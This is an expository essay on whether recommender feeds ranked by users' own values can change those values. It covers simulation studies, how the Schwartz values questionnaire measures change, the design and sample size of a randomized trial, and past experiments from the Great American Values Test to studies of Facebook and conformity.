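Critics object that the results of these models follow from the researchers' assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system shows simulated partisans content from the other side because the researchers programmed them to become more extreme in response. If the researchers had programmed the partisans to become more moderate, the system would have gained nothing from this strategy.

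Small choices in a simulation can affect its results as much as large ones. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reran an earlier simulation of whether recommenders make people's behaviour more alike. The original researchers had compared each user with the person the algorithm judged most similar, and found that every recommender made people more alike than an ideal recommender would. Winecoff and colleagues first paired users by their true preferences instead, a difference of one line of code, and found that two of the algorithms made people less alike than the ideal one did.

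Simulated users may also behave differently from real people. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content. Records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through links from other websites.

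One reply is that a simulation can be useful without being realistic. Winecoff and colleagues compare such simulations to laboratory experiments that isolate a single cause. Their example is Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, which barely resembles a real city but shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. On this view, Jiang and colleagues show only that interests narrow if clicks raise interest and nothing counteracts the increase. That inference seems valid to me, but someone still has to test whether those conditions hold.

 

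Another approach is to learn the user's behaviour from data. To infer how users' preferences change, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The method still needs an assumption about how people choose, given their preferences. The researchers also tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, and they would not be able to check its inferences this way with real users.

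Some researchers now replace the equations with language models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) criticizes earlier work for relying on mathematical rules that leave out how people influence one another through language. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 film viewers simulated by a language model saw only action and horror films and began to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But the assumption that exposure increases liking may only have moved from the equations into the language model. The higher ratings could come from descriptions of the exposure effect in its training data, or from a prompt full of horror films. *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

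### What data from real users add

Experiments on real platforms can measure how strongly recommendations affect behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million people. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. The researchers used the results to check their model of how recommendations affect viewing choices. Such a trial can estimate effects on viewing very precisely, but viewing can change without preferences changing. For example, people may watch more documentaries only because Netflix puts them first.

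Users may also have learned something about the items. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which recommendations worked more by telling people how well an item would suit them than by bringing new items to their attention. The recommendations changed people's beliefs, which changed what they consumed. Researchers using a model fitted only to consumption could mistake this for a change in taste.

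Recommendations can affect how much people say they like something, at least briefly. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants heard music after a cue predicting whether they would like it. The cues shifted ratings, especially when participants trusted the system. But participants rated the music right after listening, so the experiment didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

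A lasting change in what a feed shows does not necessarily mean that its users have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues that intervening in a feed can give the system new data and correct its mistaken estimates of users' preferences. Users' average values can also change because some people leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that the rate at which users left a commercial music platform was closely related to how well the recommendations matched their preferences. If people who care little about tradition abandon a feed full of it, the remaining users will value tradition more on average, even if nobody's values have changed.

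None of these studies estimated the push or the pull for a basic value, and a single measurement at the end of a trial could not separate them. In the toy model with a fixed weight, Marta reaches 0.68 after 12 months either with a push of 0.05 and a pull of 0.1 or with a push of 0.03 and no pull. With the pull, she levels off at 0.75 and drifts back toward 0.5 if she leaves the feed. Without the pull, she keeps rising for as long as she uses the feed and keeps the increase after she leaves. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure her values several times, including some months after she stops using the feed.

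## How a change in values is measured

Researchers usually measure basic values with a questionnaire. If a user fills one in twice, six months apart, their scores will almost certainly differ, even if they care about the same things as before. To find the change caused by the recommendations, researchers have to separate it from natural drift and from noise in people's answers.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

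The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people and asks the respondent how much each one is like her. She chooses one of six answers, from "very much like me" (6 points) to "not like me at all" (1 point). Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives the example of a woman for whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative is important". Agreeing with this portrait raises the respondent's score for self-direction, the value of thinking and acting independently.

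The portraits never mention values, so people can answer without an abstract idea of their own values. The question is also worded so that respondents start with the portrait and compare it with themselves. If Marta started with herself instead, she would think of many traits the portrait doesn't cover and might overlook a similarity in values.

The portraits also avoid current affairs, which helps separate values from attitudes. Schwartz discusses an older scale that asks people to choose among four goals for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people the scale classified as materialist changed substantially. The answers depended partly on whether inflation or unemployment was the bigger problem at the time. A feed full of news about prices could change users' answers to such a question without changing their basic values.

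*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares several lengths of the questionnaire. Most people finish the 21-question version in two to five minutes, but it only covers the ten original values. The 57-question version takes four to eight minutes and covers all 19. Answers to questions about the same value are also more consistent in the longer version, averaging 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ten values, compared with 0.57 in the short version. Low consistency is partly deliberate, because the questions about one value cover different sides of it, such as wealth and authority for power.

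### Why the scores are relative

Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's average answer across all the questions from their score on each value.

Suppose Marta's answers in January average 4.2 and she scores 5.0 for caring, so her centred score is 0.8. In June her answers average 4.6 and she scores 5.2 for caring, so her centred score is 0.6. Her raw score has risen by 0.2 but her centred score has fallen by 0.2, which means she rates caring more highly than before, but less highly relative to her other values.

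Schwartz prefers relative scores because most decisions involve a trade-off between values. Someone who rates caring at 5 and power at 2 will probably act differently from someone who rates both at 5, although their raw scores for caring are the same.

However, centring can remove real information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that people who rate all values highly may be more guided by values in general. If a feed full of moral appeals raised users' ratings of every value by the same amount, centred scores would show no change. A trial should therefore report both raw and centred scores.

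Centring also forces the changes across all the questions to add up to zero, so a rise in caring always comes with a fall somewhere else. This weakens one check on the results, the expectation that opposing values will move in opposite directions. The check is still of some use because centring doesn't determine which values fall. A rise in caring fits the circle of values if the fall is mostly in power and achievement, but not if it is mostly in tolerance.

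### Three kinds of stability

Mean-level stability means that a group's average score stays the same. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their positions relative to one another, measured by the correlation between their scores at two times. Suppose Marta scores 1.0 for caring, Jan 0.5 and Eva 0. If all three rise by 0.3, the mean rises too, but the correlation is still 1. If Marta and Eva swap scores instead, the correlation is −1, although the mean hasn't changed.

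Profile stability is the correlation between all of one person's value scores at two times, such as January and June. It shows whether the person's priorities have kept roughly the same order. It tends to be high partly because most people have similar priorities, with caring near the top and power near the bottom. Researchers therefore also calculate distinctive profile stability, which removes the average person's profile from the scores before correlating them.

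A feed that reinforces its users' values could leave the first two kinds of stability intact. If people who rate tradition above average move a little further up, and people who rate it below average move a little further down, the mean for tradition and everyone's rank can both stay the same.

### How far values drift by themselves

The average adult's values drift slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathizers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. On a nine-point scale, conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 and self-transcendence values from 6.19 to 6.41. Self-enhancement fell by 0.20, and openness to change fell by 0.18 over the first ten years and then recovered. In a representative German survey, values changed in the same directions with age,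 except that openness to change declined overall.

The largest of these changes, the rise in conservation among the activists, was about 0.38 SD over 18 years, or roughly 0.01 SD every six months. Even a small induced shift of 0.03 SD in six months would be about three times as fast.

Young people's values change faster than adults'. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 811 pupils at the beginning and end of a school year and found that the importance they gave to power rose by about 0.18 SD in nine months. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 pupils from age 15 to 18. Power over people and protecting nature became more important relative to other values, while benevolence, stimulation, hedonism and face (maintaining one's public image) became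 less important. Overall profile stability averaged 0.66, but distinctive profile stability, which excludes the group's average profile, averaged 0.45, so part of the apparent stability came from priorities that most pupils shared.

Drift can look different in raw and centred scores. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found their value priorities highly stable, except that conservation values became less stable among women after 50. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) summarise the same study as showing that individuals' ratings of all four groups of values fell on average over those years. Centred scores could not all fall, because a fall in some would require a rise in others. Participants may have come to care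 less about all four groups of values, or they may have used the scale more cautiously the second time.

A stable average can also hide a lot of individual movement. The correlations below show how well people kept their places over different periods.

| Interval | Who answered | Correlations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Students in Israel | 0.66 to 0.88 | Schwartz |
| 6 weeks | Students in Germany | 0.62 to 0.82 | Schwartz |
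| 3 months | First-year students in Britain | 0.48 to 0.76 | Bardi and colleagues |
| 9 months | Pupils, mostly in Germany | 0.58 to 0.68 | Bardi and colleagues |
| 2 years | Adults in Australia | 0.26 to 0.58 | Bardi and colleagues |
| 3 years | Pupils aged 15 to 18 | 0.30 to 0.56 | Vecchione and colleagues |
| 3.5 years | German peace activists | 0.48 to 0.69 | Smallenbroek and colleagues |

The correlations fall with time, but not smoothly, because the studies used different questionnaires and different kinds of people. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reported average correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 over two successive four-year gaps, which are higher than many of the three-month figures.

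Short intervals are the most useful for judging noise because few people's basic values change much in six weeks. Smallenbroek and Stanciu put the average correlation over that interval at 0.75. If nobody's values had changed, the differences between people's two scores would have an SD of √(2 × (1 − 0.75)), or about 0.7 SD. Roughly a third of people would appear to move by more than that through noise alone. A questionnaire therefore can't show whether a feed changed Marta in particular, which is another reason to compare large groups.

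Real changes in values follow a pattern. In four studies lasting from three months to two years, Bardi and colleagues calculated how much each person's score on each value had changed. Neighbouring values mostly changed in the same direction, and opposing values mostly changed in opposite directions. In the Australian study, people who had experienced more major life events, such as a bereavement, changed more (a correlation of 0.25).

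The pattern is only approximate, though. Over three months, stimulation and hedonism changed in opposite directions, although they are neighbours on the circle. In the same group, the averages for power and universalism both rose, although these are opposites. Researchers can use the circle as supporting evidence, but a small departure from it doesn't prove that a result is noise.

### Why before and after is not enough

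Suppose a company gives 5,000 volunteers a value-aligned feed in January, measures their values again in June, and finds a change. Some of it could be natural drift. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies that compared values at two times. In the studies where they treated the passage of time itself as the cause, the average change ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 SD across the four groups of values. These figures are rough, because the studies differed widely and Pop and David did not predict which way values would move, but drift of this size is large enough to hide any plausible effect of a feed.

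Some of the change could also be a response to the news. Bardi and colleagues cite research in Finland that found security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. A company that launched its feed in August 2001 would have seen its users' concern for security rise, whether or not the feed had any effect.

A less obvious problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. When scores have the same average and spread both times, the expected second score is:

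expected second score = r × first score

If the correlation between the two surveys (r) is 0.7 and Marta scores 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above average for caring in January, her expected score in June is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 SD above average. Her January score was probably high partly because of chance, such as her mood that day or the way she read a question, and the same luck is unlikely to recur. Her score is therefore expected to fall by 0.45 SD even if her values haven't changed.

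Regression to the mean is a particular danger for feeds that rank posts by a user's own values. If the researchers pick the value on which Marta scored highest out of 19, chance will often have raised that score. If her feed then strengthens that value by 0.10 SD, a before-and-after comparison would still show a fall of 0.35 SD, and the researchers might conclude that people tire of seeing their own values.

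A randomized control group corrects for regression to the mean if the researchers record its members' top values in January too. Those scores would fall by 0.45 SD on average, so the difference between the groups would be −0.35 − (−0.45) = 0.10 SD, which is the true effect. The researchers could also choose the values for the feed with one questionnaire and take the baseline from a second one two weeks later. Most of the regression would then happen before the trial began.

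### A trial that could answer the question

In a suitable trial, all participants would first complete the 57-question survey and set the 19 value sliders. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant to one of four feeds for six months.

| Feed | Order of posts | What a comparison with the own-values feed would show |
|---|---|---|
| Own values | By the weights the participant set | |
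| Another person's values | By the weights of a randomly chosen participant | Whether it matters that the values are the user's own |
| Engagement | The platform's usual order | What would happen if the platform replaced its ranking |
| Chronological | Newest first | How the feed compares with one that has no personalised scoring |

The feed built from another person's values lets the researchers tell whether an effect came from the match between Marta and her feed or just from seeing more posts that express values. Suppose Marta receives the settings of Jan, who turned up tradition. If her tradition score then rises more than the scores of people who received settings that left tradition unchanged, exposure to a value can shift people even when they didn't ask for it. Regression to the mean can't produce this result, because Jan's settings are unrelated to the random error in Marta's January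 answers.

Researchers should choose donors at random rather than for having opposite values. If they paired people with their opposites, the settings would depend on each person's January scores, and regression to the mean would return. Random donors will sometimes resemble the recipient, since most people rate caring highly, but researchers can measure the overlap. Participants would also have to agree in advance that they might get a feed they would not have chosen.

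The two value-ranked feeds should reorder the same pool of posts as the engagement feed, so that only the order differs. The chronological feed would be harder to match because it normally shows only posts from accounts the user follows. A difference in results between it and the other feeds could come from which posts it contains as well as from their order.

To find out whether people moved in the direction of their own settings, the researchers could give everyone a single score:

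directional shift = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₉Δ₁₉

Here each w is the weight a person set on a slider in January, and each Δ is the change in their centred score for that value. If Marta set caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, and her scores changed by 0.10 and −0.06, her directional shift is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. People on the engagement feed would get a score too, calculated from the weights they set, even though their feed didn't use them. The difference between the two groups' averages would estimate how much the value-aligned feed reinforced its users' values.

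Using one main score, chosen in advance, would also reduce false alarms. If researchers tested 19 values separately and the tests were independent, they would have a 62% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if the feed had no effect.

During the trial, participants would answer the 21-question version every month, then the full version at six months. Monthly surveys would show whether a shift was still growing or had levelled off. Because the surveys remind people of their values, a random part of each group should skip the monthly ones.

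All participants would then return to the platform's usual feed and answer the full questionnaire again one month and three months later. If the difference between the groups vanished within a month, value activation would be a likely explanation, although a change in the values themselves can also fade once its cause is gone. Participants should answer the surveys when they haven't just been scrolling, for example in the morning before they open the app.

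The trial should also measure what people do. It could pay a small bonus and let participants give some of it to charity, invite them to sign up for volunteer work, or offer them a choice of articles on an unrelated website. Participants should make these choices away from the feed, since a reminder can briefly change behaviour too. None of these choices measures a basic value directly. Someone may give less to charity only because her rent has gone up, for example. But if people said they cared more about others and gave no more than the control group, that would be evidence against a large change in their values.

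The new ranking has to reach people's phones too. A browser extension can't normally reorder posts in a phone app, so participants who scroll mostly on their phones would mostly keep seeing the old feed. Researchers would need their own app or the platform's cooperation, and they should record how much of each person's viewing the new ranking covered.

### How many people it would need

For a comparison between two feeds, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

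n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

- n is the number of people in each group who complete the trial. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain chance error.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm. With this number, a trial of a feed that has no effect will report one 5% of the time.
- 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect, in this case 80%.
- r is the correlation between the first and last surveys. Knowing people's January scores lets researchers predict part of the variation in June, and 1 − r² is the share they can't predict.
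- d is the smallest effect they want to be able to detect, in SDs.

For a six-month trial, 0.6 is a reasonable guess for r, given the correlations over three and nine months. Each group then needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.01, or about 1,000 people, to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, and about 11,150 to detect one of 0.03 SD.

| Effect to detect | No first survey (r = 0) | r = 0.6 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
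| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 1,004 | 686 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 4,014 | 2,744 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,422 | 11,150 | 7,622 |

With r at 0.6, a trial with four feeds would need about 4,000 people to detect an effect of 0.10 SD and about 45,000 to detect one of 0.03 SD. A university team could probably manage the smaller trial, but the larger one would be very hard to run without a platform's help.

Diluting the treatment greatly increases the number of participants needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. If the new ranking covers only a quarter of what participants see, and its effect shrinks in proportion, an effect of 0.10 SD becomes 0.025 SD and each group needs about 16,000 people instead of 1,000. Applying the ranking on phones as well could reduce the required sample more than any improvement to the questionnaire.

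The formula also assumes that the researchers want only an average effect. To find out whether the feed affects young people more than older ones, they would need a much larger sample. They would also need more people if they tested several main outcomes and used a stricter significance threshold for each.

### What randomization does not fix

Random assignment makes the groups similar in January, but people can still drop out. If 30% do, a trial that needs 1,004 people in each group at the end has to start with about 1,434. Recruiting more people doesn't keep the groups similar if different kinds of people leave each feed.

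If people who rate caring lower leave a feed full of posts about it, the average rating among those who remain is higher even though nobody's values have changed. Comparing each remaining person's score with their own January score would remove this error. It would not correct for people leaving because their values were changing, for instance if the people whom the posts had made more cynical left first.

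Long-running surveys of values also lose participants. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used data from 10,860 Dutch adults, while an earlier analysis of the same survey included only the 1,599 people who took part every time. They warn that people with strong social values may be more willing to keep answering, which would bias the smaller sample. A feed trial should keep surveying people who switch the new feed off, pay them as much as everyone else, and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

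Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Bardi and colleagues cite a review that found another of Schwartz's value questionnaires free of bias from people wanting to look good. But guessing what the experiment is about is a different source of bias, and participants could do this if they recognise their own settings in the feed. The feed built from another person's values helps with this if participants don't know which of the two value-ranked feeds they have. At the end, the researchers should ask participants which feed they think they had and check whether the effect appears only in those who guessed correctly.

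Friends or relatives who don't know which feed a participant had could also rate her values. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of a person's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own. These ratings would not be fully independent, because the participant might talk about her feed. Friends might also miss a small change, but they have less reason than the participant to want to please the researchers.

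The hardest problem is that the feed may change how people understand the questions. In January, Marta reads a portrait of a woman who always helps the people around her, thinks of lending her neighbour a ladder, and answers "like me". By June she has read hundreds of posts about people who foster children or nurse dying relatives. Helping now means something far more demanding to her, so she answers "a little like me" to the same portrait. Her score for caring falls, even though she may care more than before.

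Randomization can't remove this error, because the feed causes it. Researchers can check for it by giving participants a few detailed descriptions of fictional people and asking how caring each one is. If people on the value-aligned feed judge the same characters more strictly in June than the control group does, their standard has probably moved. Researchers can also test whether answers to the questions about caring still correlate in the same way in each group. This would reveal some changes in what the questions mean to participants, but not a change that affected all the questions equally.

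Researchers could ask Marta in June how she would have answered in January, with her present understanding of the question. Her answers could help explain a puzzling result, but they can't replace the ones she gave in January, because people's accounts of how their values have changed may differ from what a survey at the time would have shown. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2021) asked 934 people in four studies to rate their past, present and future values. Participants saw their values as changing over time, but younger people's accounts didn't show the trade-offs between opposing values that usually appear when researchers measure the same people repeatedly.

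## Studies that measured basic values directly

Psychologists have changed people's basic values on purpose, in one case with half an hour of reading and writing. These experiments suggest that values can change within weeks, but the participants did much more than scroll through a feed. A 2026 paper argues, on weaker evidence, that ordinary social media use also changes values, making people care more about achievement and conformity.

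### Persuading yourself to care

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to make students care more about benevolence, the value of helping the people around them. In the half-hour exercise, as Russo and colleagues describe it, students read about the benefits of focusing on others, along with evidence that people are kinder than most of us realise. They went through a checklist of common kind acts and wrote about a time they had helped someone. Then they wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did similar tasks about whether personality can change.

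Across three experiments with 142 students in total, the exercise raised benevolence, and in one it also made students more willing to volunteer. Russo and colleagues put the rise in self-transcendence values at 0.53 SD just after the exercise and 0.43 SD four weeks later. The figures come from different groups of students, so they don't show how much of the effect had faded.

Value activation is unlikely to explain an effect measured after four weeks. But the experiments were small, with about 24 people per group if the three experiments were equal in size. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two surveys, a trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about half an SD or more. Small trials that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because a lower estimate would not have been significant. Participants could also tell fairly easily from the essay which answers the researchers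 hoped for. The volunteering result slightly reduces this concern, although a student who wanted to please the researchers might have volunteered too.

Most of the 25 experiments in Russo and colleagues' review also used students, and the largest had 276 participants. Fourteen of the experiments were designed to raise only self-transcendence values, so they provide little evidence about whether the same methods would work for power or tradition.

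One experiment was closer to a feed because participants only had to watch something. School pupils saw scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions to live in the Alaskan wilderness, while a control group solved a puzzle. The viewers cared more about universalism (concern for all people and for nature), by 0.40 SD, and less about conservation values, by 0.53 SD. They filled in the questionnaire soon after the film, so these differences could easily be value activation.

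In the longest experiment, four people lived in a sealed space habitat for 180 days and answered the 21-question survey every month. Benevolence rose and universalism fell, each by about 2 SD, although these values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and usually move together. Living with the same three people for six months may have made each participant care more about those three and less about everyone else, but four participants are too few to tell.

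In *Influencing value priorities and increasing well-being*, Lekes, Hope and colleagues (2012) prompted people repeatedly, as feeds do. They asked one group of students to write for 20 minutes about two "intrinsic" values, such as close friendships or personal growth, then emailed them a question about those values every week for four weeks. The control group wrote about their daily routines. Of the 113 students, 104 completed the final survey. In the values group, students who had felt more engaged in the exercises gave intrinsic values more priority over "extrinsic" ones such as wealth and popularity, but this pattern did not appear in the control group.

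The researchers measured engagement at the end and could not assign it randomly, so students whose values were already changing may have found the emails more interesting. If engagement did cause the change, a user who scrolls past posts about caring without much thought would change less than one who stops to think about them.

### The Great American Values Test

Older studies tested for lasting change more often than suggested by the review, which covers only work since 1992 that uses Schwartz's theory. In the 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method called value self-confrontation. Participants rank their values and then see an interpretation of the ranking that makes them look bad, for example by suggesting they are selfish. The discomfort is meant to lead them to change their values.

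Rokeach and two other sociologists at Washington State University, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube, later tried this on television. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experiment leaves no doubt about television's power to influence moral values* describes what they did. At 7:30 pm on 27 February 1979, the local CBS, NBC and ABC stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State all broadcast a half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*. The stations in Yakima, a similar area that served as the control, did not.

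The presenter, actor Ed Asner, told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third out of 18 values and equality twelfth. He asked whether this meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited viewers to compare their own values with these results. The programme also promoted "a world of beauty", which it linked to protecting the environment.

Interviewers phoned 1,699 viewers straight after the broadcast. Over the following weeks, these people received letters asking for money for a theatre group for black children, women's sport at the university, and a campaign for a bottle-recycling law. The researchers had coordinated the letters, which did not mention the programme. People who had watched without interruption gave more than those who had not. The three researchers concluded that one half-hour programme could affect beliefs and behaviour for weeks or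 months, and they were worried enough about misuse to consider not publishing.

The donations are the best part of this design because viewers had no reason to connect the letters with the programme, so they were probably not giving to please the researchers. The comparison between uninterrupted viewers and everyone else is weak. Some interruptions, such as phone calls, happen by chance, but people bored by a programme about equality are also more likely to leave the room, and less likely to donate regardless of what they watched. Comparing the Tri-Cities with Yakima avoids this problem but depends on just two places, so a local event in either could have affected the result.

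Other evidence suggests that such changes can last. In a thesis on persuasion, Hollen found that a message about "a world of beauty" changed how important participants considered that value. Among those he tested again a month later, the change was slightly larger. He also cites earlier work by Rokeach in which changes lasted a year or more. In *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube and colleagues (1994) reviewed the research on self-confrontation and concluded that the method can cause long-term change, though they could not say how. Two of these reviewers had helped make the television programme.

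An ordinary feed does not confront users in this way. But a platform could do so by accident if it showed Marta's slider settings beside the average user's and she was embarrassed by how little weight she gave to equality.

### Two routes to a changed value

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that values can change through an automatic route or an effortful one. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings activates a value without her noticing, so she is unlikely to resist the influence. In one study they cite, Chinese participants fluent in English gave more priority to individualistic values when they answered a values questionnaire in English than in Chinese.

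The effect of a single cue that activates a value soon fades. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that the effect becomes permanent if cues keep activating the same value until the person habitually interprets events in terms of it. They give the example of an immigrant who hears a new language every day.

On the effortful route, something makes a person reconsider a value. Many people have never worked out why they hold their values, so just asking them for reasons can change how important they think a value is. Lasting change usually takes repeated challenges in the same direction, though one long discussion may be enough. Because people can notice the challenge and reject it, Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion, including messages in the media, causes most value change.

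A feed could use both routes. Seeing daily posts about caring would repeatedly activate that value, while setting 19 sliders would make Marta think about her values. After that, the feed would mostly affect her automatically, unless a post moved her enough to reconsider something.

Bardi and Goodwin expect persuasion to work best on values that people hold weakly or already consider quite important. Users would therefore have little reason to resist a feed ranked by their own values. A platform that promoted the same value to everyone might meet more resistance, especially if it announced what it was doing.

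Rewards can also change values. Bardi and Goodwin argue that people come to endorse the values their surroundings encourage, and that they infer their values partly from their own behaviour. If Marta posts about her father's nurses and gets 200 likes, she may begin to see herself as a caring person. Re-ranking only her feed would change what she reads, but not who sees her posts or how they respond. If everyone's feed were re-ranked, her posts about caring would reach more people and probably earn more likes. A trial that changes the feed for only a few users could therefore underestimate the effect of a full launch.

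Little direct evidence supports the model's crucial step, that small daily cues add up to a lasting change. Much of the evidence Bardi and Goodwin cite for long-term change comes from major changes in people's lives. For example, employees whose jobs required independent thinking had become more self-directed ten years later. Work takes up much of the day and affects a person's income and status, so this result doesn't show what 30 minutes of scrolling would do.

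### Did Facebook make Europeans more conformist?

Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon (2026), in *Social Media is Shifting the Values in our Societies*, argue that social media changes values by making people compare themselves with others. In their account, users who see a stream of other people's successes feel inferior and want more approval, so they come to care more about achievement (success by society's standards) and conformity (following norms and not upsetting people). The researchers expected the strongest effect in people prone to self-rumination, or repeated negative thoughts about oneself.

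Their first study used the European Social Survey, in which about 135,000 people in 15 countries answered questions about their values between 2002 and 2008. Different people took part each time, so the survey shows changes in national averages. Uysal and colleagues formed 13 pairs of culturally similar neighbouring countries and used Google searches for "Facebook" up to 2006 to decide which country in each pair had adopted social media faster. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis. For example, if conformity rose by 0.15 in the early adopter and by 0.05 in its neighbour, the estimated effect of social media is 0.10.

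Achievement rose significantly more in the early adopter in nine of the 13 pairs, and conformity in seven. The pooled effect across all pairs was 0.122 for achievement (95% confidence interval 0.082 to 0.162) and 0.099 for conformity (0.048 to 0.151).

Some countries appear in several pairs, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is. Uysal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with seven pairs that had no country in common, and the pooled effects remained. The results also held when their model let each country follow its own trend. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, since unrelated national events should have favoured the early adopter in some pairs and its neighbour in others.

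The checks cannot rule out that something else associated with early interest in Facebook caused the results. Facebook did not open to everyone aged 13 and over until September 2006, so few of the people who searched for it before then can have been regular users. Their searches may partly reflect a country's wealth, its command of English or its links with American universities. Uysal and colleagues found that the search scores correlated with actual social media use in later years. But a country that adopted social media early probably differed from its neighbour in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that such differences could explain the results.

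The timing is also a problem because the only survey after Facebook's launch was in 2008, when the financial crisis was spreading. Conformity is one of the conservation values that rose among young Europeans during that crisis. If the crisis hit early adopters harder or sooner, the estimated effect of Facebook would include the effect of the crisis.

The effect also looks too large for the number of people who could have caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that by 2008 the share of people using Facebook was 10 percentage points higher in the early-adopting country than in its neighbour. If only users' values changed, each additional user's achievement score would have had to rise by 1.22 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, to raise the national average by 0.122. The required rise would be smaller if users also influenced people who were not on Facebook, but that influence would have had to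 spread very quickly.

Uysal and colleagues focus on two values, so their results don't show whether opposing values, such as universalism and independent thought, became relatively less important, as the circle of values would predict. Researchers could test this with existing data from the European Social Survey, which covers all ten of Schwartz's original values.

### Five minutes of Facebook

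In the second study, Uysal and colleagues recruited 644 British people who used both Facebook and LinkedIn, and randomly assigned them to spend five minutes on their own Facebook feed, their own LinkedIn feed or the BBC's news page. Participants then answered questions about their values and their need for approval. The analysis included the 600 who could summarise what they had seen.

On average, browsing social media did not increase the need for approval. Mean scores were 3.75 for the BBC group, 3.73 for LinkedIn and 3.68 for Facebook (p = 0.68, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about two thirds of the time). But need for approval was higher after Facebook than after the BBC among people high in self-rumination, and lower among people low in it. There was no such pattern for LinkedIn.

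Uysal and colleagues then estimated an "indirect effect" on each value by multiplying how much Facebook changed the need for approval by how closely that need was related to the value. Only the first number comes from a randomized comparison. People who want approval may care about achievement for other reasons, such as having demanding parents, so a positive indirect effect doesn't prove that five minutes of Facebook made anyone value achievement more.

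The third study was a nationally representative survey of 1,000 British people. It used the same calculation, but replaced the five minutes of browsing with daily time on social media. The researchers asked for screenshots of participants' phone records and analysed only the 598 people whose records matched their answers. This improves on asking people to guess their screen time, but it excluded 40% of the sample.

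The table gives the indirect effects from both studies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Self-rumination | Facebook vs BBC: achievement | Facebook vs BBC: conformity | Daily use: achievement | Daily use: conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.114 (−0.243 to −0.005) | −0.112 (−0.237 to −0.008) | −0.010 (−0.029 to 0.001) | −0.031 (−0.070 to 0.007) |
| Average | −0.005 (−0.083 to 0.073) | −0.005 (−0.082 to 0.071) | 0.003 (−0.005 to 0.019) | 0.010 (−0.020 to 0.042) |
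| 1 SD above average | 0.104 (−0.001 to 0.215) | 0.103 (0.001 to 0.216) | 0.016 (0.001 to 0.046) | 0.051 (0.008 to 0.097) |

For people with average self-rumination, every estimate is close to zero. Uysal and colleagues write that in the third study, social media use had a significant effect on people with average or high self-rumination, but their figures support this only for high self-rumination.

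In the Facebook experiment, even the effects at high self-rumination are borderline, with one interval just including zero and the other just excluding it. The effect is clearer among people 2 SD above average, at 0.213 for achievement (0.042 to 0.405), but only about 2% of people would score that high if scores followed a bell curve. People 2 SD below average show a fall of almost the same size.

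Facebook may really have opposite effects on people who ruminate more and people who ruminate little. The researchers had predicted a stronger effect among those who ruminate more, and an earlier experiment with 212 people also suggested this. They had not predicted a fall among those who ruminate little, and suggested afterwards that Facebook may reassure them. However, participants seem to have answered the rumination questions after browsing. If Facebook changed their answers, people with the same rumination score in different experimental groups would no longer be comparable.

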